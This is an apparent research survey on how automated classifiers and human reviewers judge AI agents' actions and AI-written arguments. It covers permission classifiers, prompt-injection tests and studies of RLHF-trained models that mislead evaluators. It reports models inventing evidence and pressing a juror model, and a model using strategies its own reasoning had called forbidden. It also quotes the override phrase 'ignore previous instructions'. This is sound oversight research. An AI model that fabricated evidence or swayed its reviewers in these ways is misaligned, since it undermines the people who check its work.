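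Models can do much better when the permission is explicit. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, gave eight automated reviewers the same operations with different evidence of permission. For instance, a refund might be allowed while an employee has delegated authority and forbidden once that authority is withdrawn. Two of the eight reviewers judged all 160 cases correctly, although one of them wrongly refused 174 of 767 permitted requests in a second test based on public access-control policies. The study did not include Anthropic's classifier, but it suggests that part of the problem is that even a careful reader could not confidently interpret requests like "clean up the PR".

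### More evidence, but still no explanations

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier in response, mainly by giving it more information about the environment. Its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

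The added information comes from sources other than the agent's account of its work. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved changes, Claude Code itself checks whether there are any and shows the classifier the result. In the branch case, the application could similarly look up when each branch last changed. The classifier also reads the project's file of standing instructions. Anthropic still says that it removes tool outputs from the requests that Claude Code itself sends to the classifier. However, Anthropic's servers now review the actions in many sessions, and Anthropic does not say what those servers see.

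The rules on consent are also stricter. A user who wants to clear a block has to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch in a force-push, so "You can force-push" is not enough. An approval normally covers one action, and for some actions, such as sending secrets outside the organization, no approval in the conversation is enough. A user can also forbid an action by saying "don't push", but Claude Code condenses long sessions and may lose that message, so Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

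An experiment with a different system supports giving the approver more evidence. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, recorded what changed, and then asked a model whether to keep the result. They paired each of 102 tasks in which a tool did hidden damage with a safe version that used the same request and command. In the table, "harm" is the share of dangerous tasks that ended in damage, and "blocked" is the share of safe versions where the approver blocked the command.

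| What the approver read | Without observed effects | With observed effects |
|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% harm, 52.0% blocked | 1.0% harm, none blocked |
| Whole dialogue | 17.6% harm, 61.8% blocked | 7.8% harm, 1.0% blocked |

When the approver couldn't see the observed effects, reading the dialogue reduced harm but led it to block even more safe commands. Showing it the effects reduced both harm and the number of safe commands blocked. When the approver could see the effects, adding the dialogue raised the number of harmed tasks from one to eight. That fits Anthropic's finding that extra text can make a judge worse, though the numbers are small and each task ran only once. The damage in these tasks was also recognizable without knowing what the user wanted, so the experiment doesn't show that an approver can do without the user's request.

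### What other developers let their reviewers read

Other companies have built similar reviewers and made different choices about the agent's text.

| Product | Agent's messages | Tool outputs | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Checks run by the application |
| Codex | Yes, but not hidden reasoning | Yes | Reviewer can run read-only checks |
| Bionic | Yes | No | None described |
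| Cursor | Not specified | Not specified | Reviewer can open files |

OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the automated reviewer for Codex, its coding agent, refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, a false approval rate of 9.7%. Anthropic's 17% rate came from real sessions, so the two aren't directly comparable. OpenAI's figure also falls within the uncertainty around Anthropic's, so the difference is almost no evidence about which choice of inputs is better.

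A test that Anthropic commissioned has a similar problem. None of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model with Codex's reviewer. But only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models with auto mode off. The models resisted nearly all the attacks without the classifier, so it had very few left to block.

LM Studio's *How Auto Review works in Bionic* (2026) gives the best argument for showing the reviewer the agent's messages. Agents often propose something, and users reply "OK, go for it". A reviewer that can't see the proposal doesn't know what the user agreed to. But LM Studio also noticed that reviewers began to "sympathize" with the agent and approve whatever it wanted in order to get the job done. So it had the reviewer rate a command's risk and the user's authorization separately, without telling the reviewer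 which ratings lead to approval. LM Studio gives no error rates, so it is hard to know how well this works.

Gomes and McPeak of Cursor explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that their classifier can open files, including any script that a command runs. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. Cursor's *Run Modes* describes the same file checks, but neither account specifies whether the classifier reads the agent's messages.

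### What carries over to a human approver

Anthropic later compared its classifier with people. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, changed one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier blocked 89% of them. In 800 cases the classifier blocked a command that the tester approved, and the reverse happened six times.

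The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. The study also did not vary what either judge could read, so it can't show that hiding the agent's prose made the classifier do better. The classifier may have done better just because it checked every action it was given. Anthropic said at launch that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action.

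The argument for ignoring an agent's claim that something is safe also applies to human reviewers. There is less reason to hide tool outputs from them, because a developer who finds "ignore previous instructions" in a file is unlikely to obey it, and the outputs may contain evidence the developer needs, such as the list of branches. People also need more help understanding the command, since even harmless commands can run to several lines of dense code, as LM Studio's examples show.

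When judging consent, the developer who typed "clean up the PR" knows whether they meant to allow a force-push, so they should make the classifier's most common mistake less often. A colleague or paid reviewer who did not write the request lacks this advantage.

It is also harder to keep the agent's text from a human reviewer. The classifier gets a filtered transcript, so the agent's messages can't influence it, but a developer who has worked with the agent all afternoon has already read its explanations. Hiding the last one from the approval prompt does not undo the effect of the others.

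## Do AI-written arguments lead people to approve wrong work?

Researchers have repeatedly found that AI-written text changes people's opinions. But they have much less evidence that it leads reviewers to approve wrong work, and the best-known experiment on that question has drawn serious criticism.

### AI against champion debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in experiments with almost 19,000 text conversations, mostly about British policy issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a partner who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the partner was a person or an AI.

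The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points on average, compared with 6.9 for professional canvassers and 4.7 for ordinary online workers. The AI systems moved people by about 13 points. In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

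The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it wrote. It wrote 294 words per reply and sent them almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted how far people's views shifted better than the number of accurate claims did. A long report in which an agent describes its own work might have the same advantage, but a one-line reassurance under a command doesn't.

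Participants were also very bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found far less persuasion in ordinary chatbot use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot, but had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

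Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026) similarly argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if every campaign and intelligence agency has access to superhuman persuasion, we should see its effects by now, and that there is no evidence of them.

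This is much less reassuring for oversight. A voter can ignore a chatbot's views on taxes, but a reviewer's job is to consider the AI's work, and the reviewer often gets the AI's case for it at the moment of decision. Persuasion fades, but that doesn't help the reviewer much if the AI has already deleted a branch with their approval. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, mostly about ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

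### How approving work differs from holding an opinion

An average shift in opinion on policy questions can't be converted into a rate of false approvals. Policy questions have no established correct answers, so someone who moves 13 points towards a policy has not necessarily made a mistake and may have learned something. A reviewer's decision can be wrong, but a change in confidence matters only if it changes the decision. The earlier reviewer approves an action only if the chance of harm is below 5%. If an argument raises this reviewer's confidence in the safety of a deletion from 60% to 73%, the reviewer still refuses, but if confidence rises from 85% to 98%, the reviewer approves.

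Hackenburg and colleagues counted the people who switched sides, which is the closest they come to measuring changed decisions. Among those who began by opposing the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

Also, unlike these participants, reviewers can open the list of branches, run the program or look something up, and their job is to be right. The participants had no reason to check anything, so their failure to notice false claims shows how people treat information in a casual chat rather than what they could do with time and tools.

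A reviewer also knows that an AI wrote the text, but this may not be much protection. The 2026 study *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* tested warnings on 60 policy issues where AI persuasion was known to work. Before the chat, some participants saw a card disclosing that the chatbot was meant to persuade them and reproducing its instructions. The card reduced persuasion on all 60 issues, by an estimated 2 points or more on each, whereas an AI label alone did little. Most reviewers have only the equivalent of the label. A similar card would hardly be possible for a coding agent, because nobody instructs one to win approval at any cost, and a warning that it intends to persuade reviewers would often be false.

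Reviewers might therefore do better than these participants, since they can check, or worse, since they often judge work that they don't fully understand.

### Reviewers who did their own research

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in which people judged an AI's answers in fields they mostly didn't know. The questions covered law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers. Participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right. It was right 75% of the time, so anyone who accepted all its answers would have scored 75%.

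In one experiment, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI chatbot. They were right 55% of the time before the discussion and 71% after it. They would have done slightly better by accepting the answers the chatbot gave when asked directly.

The combined figure does not separate out the questions the AI got wrong. Each of the 192 participants had exactly one question on which the AI's direct answer was wrong, and 72 of them reached the right answer to it. In 20 of those 72 cases, the chatbot happened to support the right answer during the discussion. In only 40 did participants draw out contradictions or piece together the answer from its replies.

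In the other 120 cases, or about 63%, the participant did not reach the right answer. Some people would have chosen the wrong answer anyway, but the discussions did push people in the wrong direction. When the chatbot's answer was wrong, the odds that participants gave to it still rose about 2.2-fold on average. They rose about 4.5-fold when it was right, so the discussions did carry some information about which answer was right.

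Half of the participants also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the discussion. Reading them made no significant difference to overall accuracy, although these participants did better on the questions the AI had gotten wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it is weaker evidence.

The other experiment gave reviewers much better conditions. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers who had done well on a trial task and gave each 48 questions over several weeks. Participants estimated the chance that each answer to a question was right, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, and estimated again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes before giving a final estimate. Half the participants also received a list of AI-written questions to look into.

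Participants who had the list of suggested questions did no better than those without it, scoring 73% compared with 74%. In the first wave of recruits, people with the list did slightly but significantly worse. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help a non-expert.

Both groups grew more confident in the AI's answer after doing their own research, even when the answer was wrong. This happened even among participants who earned an extra $15 for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims, including claims that didn't settle the question.

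One of the Lojban questions shows how this could happen. Participants had to choose between two translations of a sentence about crying at a funeral. The translations differed in only one word, which meant "cry" in one and "scream" in the other. GPT-4's explanation began by confirming that the opening words, which both translations shared, meant "at the funeral, I". The research list also included checking those words. A diligent reviewer could look them up, find that the AI was right about them, and feel more confident in its answer without learning anything about which translation was correct.

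Everyone in the main experiment saw both the answer and the explanation, so the results can't separate the effect of the argument from that of the answer alone. Knowing which answer the AI preferred might have been enough to bias the research.

A comparison group of ten people researched the same questions without any AI help. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more. Two of them got about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the AI's answers, and two others got only 50% and 58%. Seeing the AI's answers may have moved everyone's scores closer to the AI's own 75%, helping the weakest reviewers and holding back the strongest, though ten people are too few to be sure. If that is what happened, it is bad for oversight, because a reviewer who just follows the AI's decisions adds almost nothing.

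In an earlier, more encouraging study, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people working with a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone, and suggested that cross-examining the model had helped. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that, on factual exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to be right. Participants may instead have followed a simpler rule of answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's.

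That rule works only while people know things the model doesn't, so its advantage should shrink as models improve. The evidence for it is indirect. People probably talked longer about harder questions, so the pattern doesn't show that talking did harm. It also doesn't explain why people beat the model on Bowman and colleagues' other task, reading comprehension.

The models in these experiments date from 2023 and are far weaker than current ones. A more accurate AI makes it even harder for a reviewer to do better than accepting everything. Suppose an AI gives 98 correct answers out of 100, and the reviewer wrongly rejects 3% of the correct ones. Even if the reviewer caught both errors, the review would result in about three mistakes, compared with two from accepting everything. The reviewer may still be worth having if false approvals do much more harm than false rejections, as they do for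 a production database.

### Training a model on approval

RLHF can teach a model to exploit weaknesses that its raters share, which could make its errors harder to catch. To test whether this makes human reviewers worse at judging a model's work, Wen and colleagues had people evaluate the same models before and after RLHF.

In the question-answering task, a small language model read a passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The evaluators, 35 freelancers who were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They could search the passage for support but had no time to read it all, because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. They were therefore bound to rely heavily on the model's argument.

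In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could write and run their own tests.

Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model was trained to imitate people's judgments of similar arguments. The other was trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the problem's two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that evaluators usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

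| Task and reward | False approvals before RLHF | False approvals after RLHF | All evaluation errors, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Question answering, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

The false approval rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the comparison uses the same questions. The models became barely more accurate, but evaluators approved their work more often. Evaluators used the full three minutes with both versions of the question-answering model, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness doesn't explain the increase in approvals.

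The question-answering model made up evidence before and after training, but the made-up evidence was more convincing after training. In one case it produced fake quotations with detailed economic statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The arguments also became more consistent. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed the error.

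The programs themselves were enough to mislead evaluators. After training, the model's incorrect programs often passed every test the evaluator wrote. In one case, the evaluator approved a program that passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests for its problem, but not the untrained model's program, which passed 58.3%. The trained model's code was also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their tests. Harder tests might have prevented these false approvals, but hiding the AI's explanations would not have, because training had adapted the programs to the evaluators' checks.

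### A reward model that never saw the passage

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this work and found serious problems in its code. In the question-answering task, the reward models were not given the passage. They scored each argument using only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, so they could not distinguish a real quotation from an invented one.

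The model in training couldn't see much of the passage either, because the code cut it off after fewer than 500 tokens. In about 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question, according to a check that the critics ran with GPT-4o. The model could hardly learn to answer correctly, and its judge couldn't have recognized a correct answer, so training could only make the arguments sound more plausible. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

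The programming task had milder faults. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, so the model sometimes saw only part of a problem. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the model to write dense code. That would explain some of the loss of readability without any pressure to mislead reviewers.

Chandna and colleagues then corrected one of the three settings, question answering with the general reward. They gave both models the full passage, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy now rose along with the reward during training, from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%.

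The critics also removed the text again, as in the original code, while keeping their other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that the missing text had stopped the model from learning the task. But the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the newer model or the added reasoning must account for part of the difference. The critics lacked the resources for the further runs needed to find out which, since each run took eight high-end processors about three days.

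According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that they had limited the information by design, because real raters also work with limited information. The first author added that human judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole story either. The critics object that the paper never mentioned limiting the information by design, and that the judges in the earlier study had other sources of information.

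The researchers' defence is only partly convincing. A rater with three minutes will miss things but can still check a suspicious quotation against the passage, which a reward model without the passage can't do. The model is therefore a poor stand-in for a rater who is merely short of time, though a fair one for a rater who has no means of checking the work.

The critics accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on feedback from users. But they question how strongly it happens when developers train on ratings from paid annotators, and think the originally reported effects are probably much too large. They did not repeat the human evaluations, the programming task or the question-answering task with the other reward model.

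Evaluators who had the passage did approve more wrong answers after the model was trained, but the cause looks different. The model had learned to write its arguments for a judge that saw only the arguments. Anthropic's auto mode does almost the reverse, showing the judge the agent's actions and none of its prose. The experiment is good evidence against training a model with a judge that reads the argument for an answer but can't see the evidence, and weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF.

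The corrected model might still mislead people when it is wrong. It gave wrong answers to 28% of the questions, and Chandna and colleagues did not measure how often people would have approved those. Suppose the rate of false approval rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as it did in the original experiment. Out of 100 answers, false approvals would fall from about 24 to 20 because the model makes fewer errors, but the reviewer would catch only 8 errors instead of 27. A developer who looked only at accuracy wouldn't notice that training had made the reviewer much less useful.

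### Training a model only to persuade

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, deliberately removed accuracy from the reward. They trained small language models to play a prosecutor, using records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey from 1674 to 1913. Unlike Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, who had to report every result honestly, the models could make things up. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so invented facts were fairly easy to identify.

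Another AI model played the juror. The prosecutor sent it three messages, and after each one the juror reported how likely it was to convict. The prosecutor's reward was the increase in this probability, plus a small bonus for using the right format.

When the juror started at a 10% probability of conviction, the untrained prosecutors raised it by 49 points (smaller model) and 37 points (larger model). After training, both models raised it by 86 points, but the number of invented facts had also risen, from about one per case to more than six.

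Of the 11 dishonest or coercive strategies that Wei and colleagues tracked, the prosecutors' use of three increased the most: inventing evidence, misrepresenting real evidence, and directly pressing the juror to change its mind, with lines such as "I urge you to update your belief". Inventing evidence also became more common in tasks the models had not trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

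Honest methods, such as logical appeals, were also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, but the reward did not favor them over lies.

The models may have made some of their false claims unintentionally. As training went on, they became worse at recognizing their own false claims when asked about them, and they made even more mistakes when asked mid-trial than when asked separately. This is another way for an AI to mislead a judge without meaning to, and asking it whether a claim is true won't reliably expose the error.

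It was difficult to stop the models from using dishonest or coercive strategies. Telling them which strategies were unacceptable helped at first, but the benefit wore off during training. In some cases, a model's written reasoning identified a strategy as forbidden, and the model used it anyway. Training the models to detect invented claims made them almost perfect at detection but barely changed how often they used these strategies.

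Directly penalizing each such strategy worked better. It cut their use by more than half, though the models also became much less persuasive than those trained without the penalty. The penalty reduced pressure on the juror more than it reduced distortion of the facts, which is unfortunate for oversight because a reviewer can probably recognize a pushy message more easily than a false one.

The juror was always a model, and the same model also checked the transcripts for dishonest strategies. The results therefore show only what persuades that model. A human reviewer might be harder to fool, or might be fooled by different things.

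Some evidence suggests that training for persuasion also works on people. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds* describes an earlier experiment in which chatbots trained to persuade were up to 51% more convincing than those without such training. Arguments packed with facts and evidence were the most persuasive but tended to be less accurate. These conversations were also about politics, so they don't show how often a reviewer would approve wrong work.

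Ordinary RLHF is also less one-sided than the Old Bailey experiment. Raters can reward a correct answer and mark down one they find to be false, while a lie hurt the prosecutor only if it made the juror less likely to convict. The less raters can check, the more RLHF resembles the experiment. If they can't check anything, they reward a convincing falsehood as much as a convincing truth.

### Two experiments still to run

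None of these studies showed reviewers the same wrong answer with and without the AI's one-sided argument for it. We can reasonably infer from them that the arguments cause false approvals, but the answers themselves, or trust in the AI's general record, could explain some of the effect. A direct test would show one group the answer alone and another group the answer with the argument, and would also include enough correct answers to measure false rejections. If reviewers approved 40% of wrong answers without the argument, detecting a rise to 50% would take about 390 judgments of wrong answers in each group, and more if each person judged several.

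The claim that ordinary RLHF makes a model's errors more convincing needs a different test. Researchers would have to train a model with a judge that can see the evidence, as Chandna and colleagues did, and then show the model's remaining errors to people who have a few minutes to check them, as Wen and colleagues did.

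## Which parts of an AI's output help a reviewer, and which mislead?

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) came close to running the first of those two experiments in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, though they tested a chatbot's answers to questions instead of an agent's work. They gave 308 people difficult questions along with the chatbot's answers, some right and some wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, clickable sources, both or neither. Explanations made people more likely to adopt an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made people less likely to adopt wrong answers and more likely to adopt right ones, though the increase was smaller than with explanations.

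Explanations and sources have different effects on reviewers, which is easy to miss because they often appear in the same message. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on AI advice, distinguishes features that make an answer easier to check from features that make it look more authoritative. If designers can separate the two, they may be able to help reviewers check an answer without making it more persuasive.

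### When the explanation is wrong

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) measured how much a wrong explanation can hurt. Eighty people judged Wikipedia-based claims that others had written to be hard to check. For each claim, GPT-3.5 read ten retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs and explained whether the claim was true. It was right 78% of the time. The participants were in five groups of 16, and each group saw different material.

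| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| AI explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and AI explanation | 87% | 43% |
| AI explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people with the explanation scored 74% and people with the passages scored 73%. The explanation took one minute per claim, compared with two and a half for the passages. The explanation left people worse than chance at catching the AI's errors, but a designer who looked only at those averages would choose it.

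Giving people the passages as well did not clearly solve the problem. They spent 2.7 minutes per claim, so they probably read the passages, but they still caught fewer of the AI's errors than people who had only the passages (43% compared with 54%). With 16 people in each group, that gap could be due to chance.

People who resisted a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. For example, one explanation called a claim false and then listed facts showing it was true. Kim and colleagues also found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations were inconsistent. This protection may not last, because Wen and colleagues found that training a model on approval made its arguments more consistent, including those for wrong answers.

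### Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance

A person who accepts a wrong answer from an AI might have made the same mistake alone, so not every such error is over-reliance. In the study by Si and colleagues, people with no help correctly judged 49% of the claims that the AI got wrong. The AI's explanation lowered accuracy on those claims to 35%. Only that 14-point drop is over-reliance, so measuring it requires a group that works without the AI.

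Under-reliance, the share of cases in which the AI was right and the reviewer still got it wrong, was 13% for people who read the explanation. A reviewer who accepts every AI answer has no under-reliance, so a low figure is good only if over-reliance is also low.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) applies the same idea to individual legal requirements that reviewers had to check. It counts over-reliance when an assisted reviewer follows a wrong recommendation on a requirement that unassisted reviewers got right, and appropriate reliance when an assisted reviewer follows a right recommendation on one that unassisted reviewers got wrong. Reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes and gained more accuracy from its good advice than they lost from its bad advice. However, that comparison counts a false approval as no worse than a false rejection.

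### Ten versions of one assistant

The most detailed test of what to show a reviewer comes from Google DeepMind. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built a fact-checking assistant and showed different parts of its output to different reviewers. The reviewers judged whether sentences were accurate, and they could search the web themselves. The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot, then called Bard, gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers rated each sentence, and the majority rating was used as the correct label.

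The assistant splits the sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations from the results, explains what the quotations show about each claim, and gives its verdicts. A program checks that the quotations match the search results word for word. Jain and colleagues ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict among the runs that passed the format checks. They used the share of those runs that agreed with the verdict as the assistant's confidence.

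In one sample output, the assistant assesses a sentence about strawberries and vitamin C. It reasons that adults need 40 mg a day and 100 grams of strawberries provide 58.8 mg, so strawberries are a good source. It rates the sentence "accurate" with 95% confidence. But according to one of the quotations, fresh strawberries generally contain anywhere from 5 to 50 mg per 100 grams, which the reasoning leaves out. The verdict may well be right, but a reviewer who reads only the reasoning won't know that the sources disagree.

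Overall, the assistant judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, while individual reviewers working without it judged 75.1% correctly. But on the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower, it was correct only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of unassisted reviewers. Jain and colleagues therefore let the assistant decide the other sentences and sent these 280 to people. They wanted to know whether an assistant could still help people on sentences that it judged less accurately than they did.

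The study had ten groups of about 72 reviewers each. One group worked without the assistant. A second saw only its search results, and a third also saw the selected quotations, which the study calls evidence. Six groups saw various combinations that included the assistant's reasoning, verdicts or confidence. The last group saw two full outputs without confidence scores, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate.

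### What helped and what did harm

The table shows how often individual reviewers were correct on the 280 sentences.

| What reviewers saw | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | No significant change | No significant change | 68.7% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |
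| Two opposed outputs | No significant change | No significant change | 64.9% |

Jain and colleagues report that reasoning with verdicts significantly lowered accuracy when the assistant was wrong. The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in that row.

A reviewer who judged all 280 sentences would make about 91 mistakes without help, 75 with evidence, and 85 with evidence, reasoning and verdicts. Showing all three prevents about 25 mistakes on sentences the assistant got right, but causes about 18 new ones on sentences it got wrong. Evidence alone prevents fewer mistakes but doesn't seem to cause new ones.

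If reviewers kept reacting as they do in the table, they would be more accurate with the assistant's full case, including its reasoning and verdict, than with evidence alone once the assistant was right about 74% of the time. But once it was right about 76% of the time, accepting its verdicts without review would be more accurate than either. If all errors are equally bad, showing the full case is therefore the best choice only in the narrow range between those two figures.

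People were significantly less accurate on cases the assistant got wrong when they saw its verdict with either its reasoning and evidence or its confidence score. The drop was smaller and not statistically significant when they saw the verdict alone or the reasoning without the verdict. These results therefore do not single out the reasoning as the cause of the harm. Perhaps people discount a bare verdict but accept one that comes with support, though the study did not report a direct test of the difference between the two.

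The overall advantage of evidence is also less certain than it looks in the table. Evidence was the only one of nine kinds of assistance to beat the unassisted group significantly (p = 0.023), but one such result in nine comparisons could easily be due to chance. It was also not significantly better overall than most of the other kinds. The harm from reasoning with verdicts is much harder to explain by chance (p < 0.001).

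Showing people outputs that argued for opposing sides removed the over-reliance, but people did no better than with no output. They may have ignored the text, which was twice as long as in the next-longest display. The assistant also wasn't trained to argue for both sides, so this was a weak test of debate. Similarly, the two-sided explanations in the study by Si and colleagues reduced errors when the AI was wrong but lost much of the benefit when it was right.

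Neither warnings nor bonuses prevented over-reliance. The assistant's output appeared in a box with a warning that it could be misleading, and each verdict carried the label "could be incorrect". In a separate run, reviewers could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Unassisted reviewers did better on the sentences the assistant got wrong when offered this bonus (67.1%, compared with 61.4% without it), but reviewers who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse than unassisted reviewers. With the bonus, evidence no longer gave reviewers a significant advantage over working alone.

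Every kind of assistance made reviewers slower, and evidence slowed them more than several other kinds did. Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have been opening the linked pages. If so, evidence may help partly by getting people to investigate further, and a reviewer under time pressure might miss that benefit.

### What the combined system still misses

Jain and colleagues then collected more ratings from people who had the evidence, took a majority vote on each of the 280 sentences, and combined these votes with the assistant's verdicts on the rest.

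| Who decides | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences | Approximate errors |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant alone | 87.7% | 236 |
| Assistant, with unassisted people on the 280 | 89.3% | 205 |
| Assistant, with people who see evidence on the 280 | 91.3% | 167 |

The result in the last row may be slightly too favorable. The additional ratings came from a pool that included people from earlier rounds, so practice may explain some of the gain. The 62% cutoff also came from the sentences that Jain and colleagues used to measure the result, and a cutoff chosen in advance might have done slightly worse.

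The system sends people only the sentences that the assistant is unsure about. About 125 of the remaining 167 errors are in sentences it was confident about, so no person reviewed those sentences, and a better display can't fix the errors. This matters even more if the AI might be confidently wrong about something dangerous.

The method also depends on the AI being less confident on the items where people would do better. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested it on other tasks, including expert knowledge, long documents and spotting deception. Adding people's judgments raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. The AI was wrong and people were right on 8.9% of the items, and the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which items those were.

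Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on questions where its confidence was low. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points, which was not significant, on those it got wrong. Showing two candidates did not produce the large drop that Jain and colleagues saw with a single supported verdict. No group saw evidence without explanations, so the study can't show whether the main DeepMind finding holds outside fact-checking.

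### Reviewers with more practice

Reviewers improved with practice. In a later wave of the DeepMind study, unassisted reviewers judged 74.1% of the 280 difficult sentences correctly, up from 67.3%. Seeing evidence no longer improved their accuracy significantly, and seeing the full output, including verdicts and confidence, lowered it to 70.0%.

Practised reviewers may have learned to find good evidence themselves, so the assistant's quotations added little. Its verdicts could still sway them, and those verdicts were right only 60.5% of the time on these sentences. Without the confidence score, the harm was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

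The same might be true of a developer who already knows how to check when each branch last changed. An agent's list of dates would save this developer from running a command, but a message like "safe, 95% confident" could make their decision worse. A newcomer who wouldn't think to check the dates could gain more from the list.

### How far this resembles an agent defending its own work

The DeepMind assistant checked sentences it had not written, so its role was closer to a critic's than to that of an author under review. It had no incentive to favor a particular verdict, and nobody trained it to win approval. Its errors could lead reviewers to approve inaccurate sentences or reject accurate ones, and the study's over-reliance figures don't separate the two.

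However, Jain and colleagues did select its output partly for its appeal to people. An average of 33 runs per sentence passed the format checks. Of those that agreed with the final verdict, the researchers showed reviewers the one that scored highest on a reward model trained on people's preferences. This is like the earlier example of an agent that writes seven justifications and shows the best one. Nobody was trying to mislead the reviewers, but they usually saw the most appealing of many attempts, even when the verdict was wrong.

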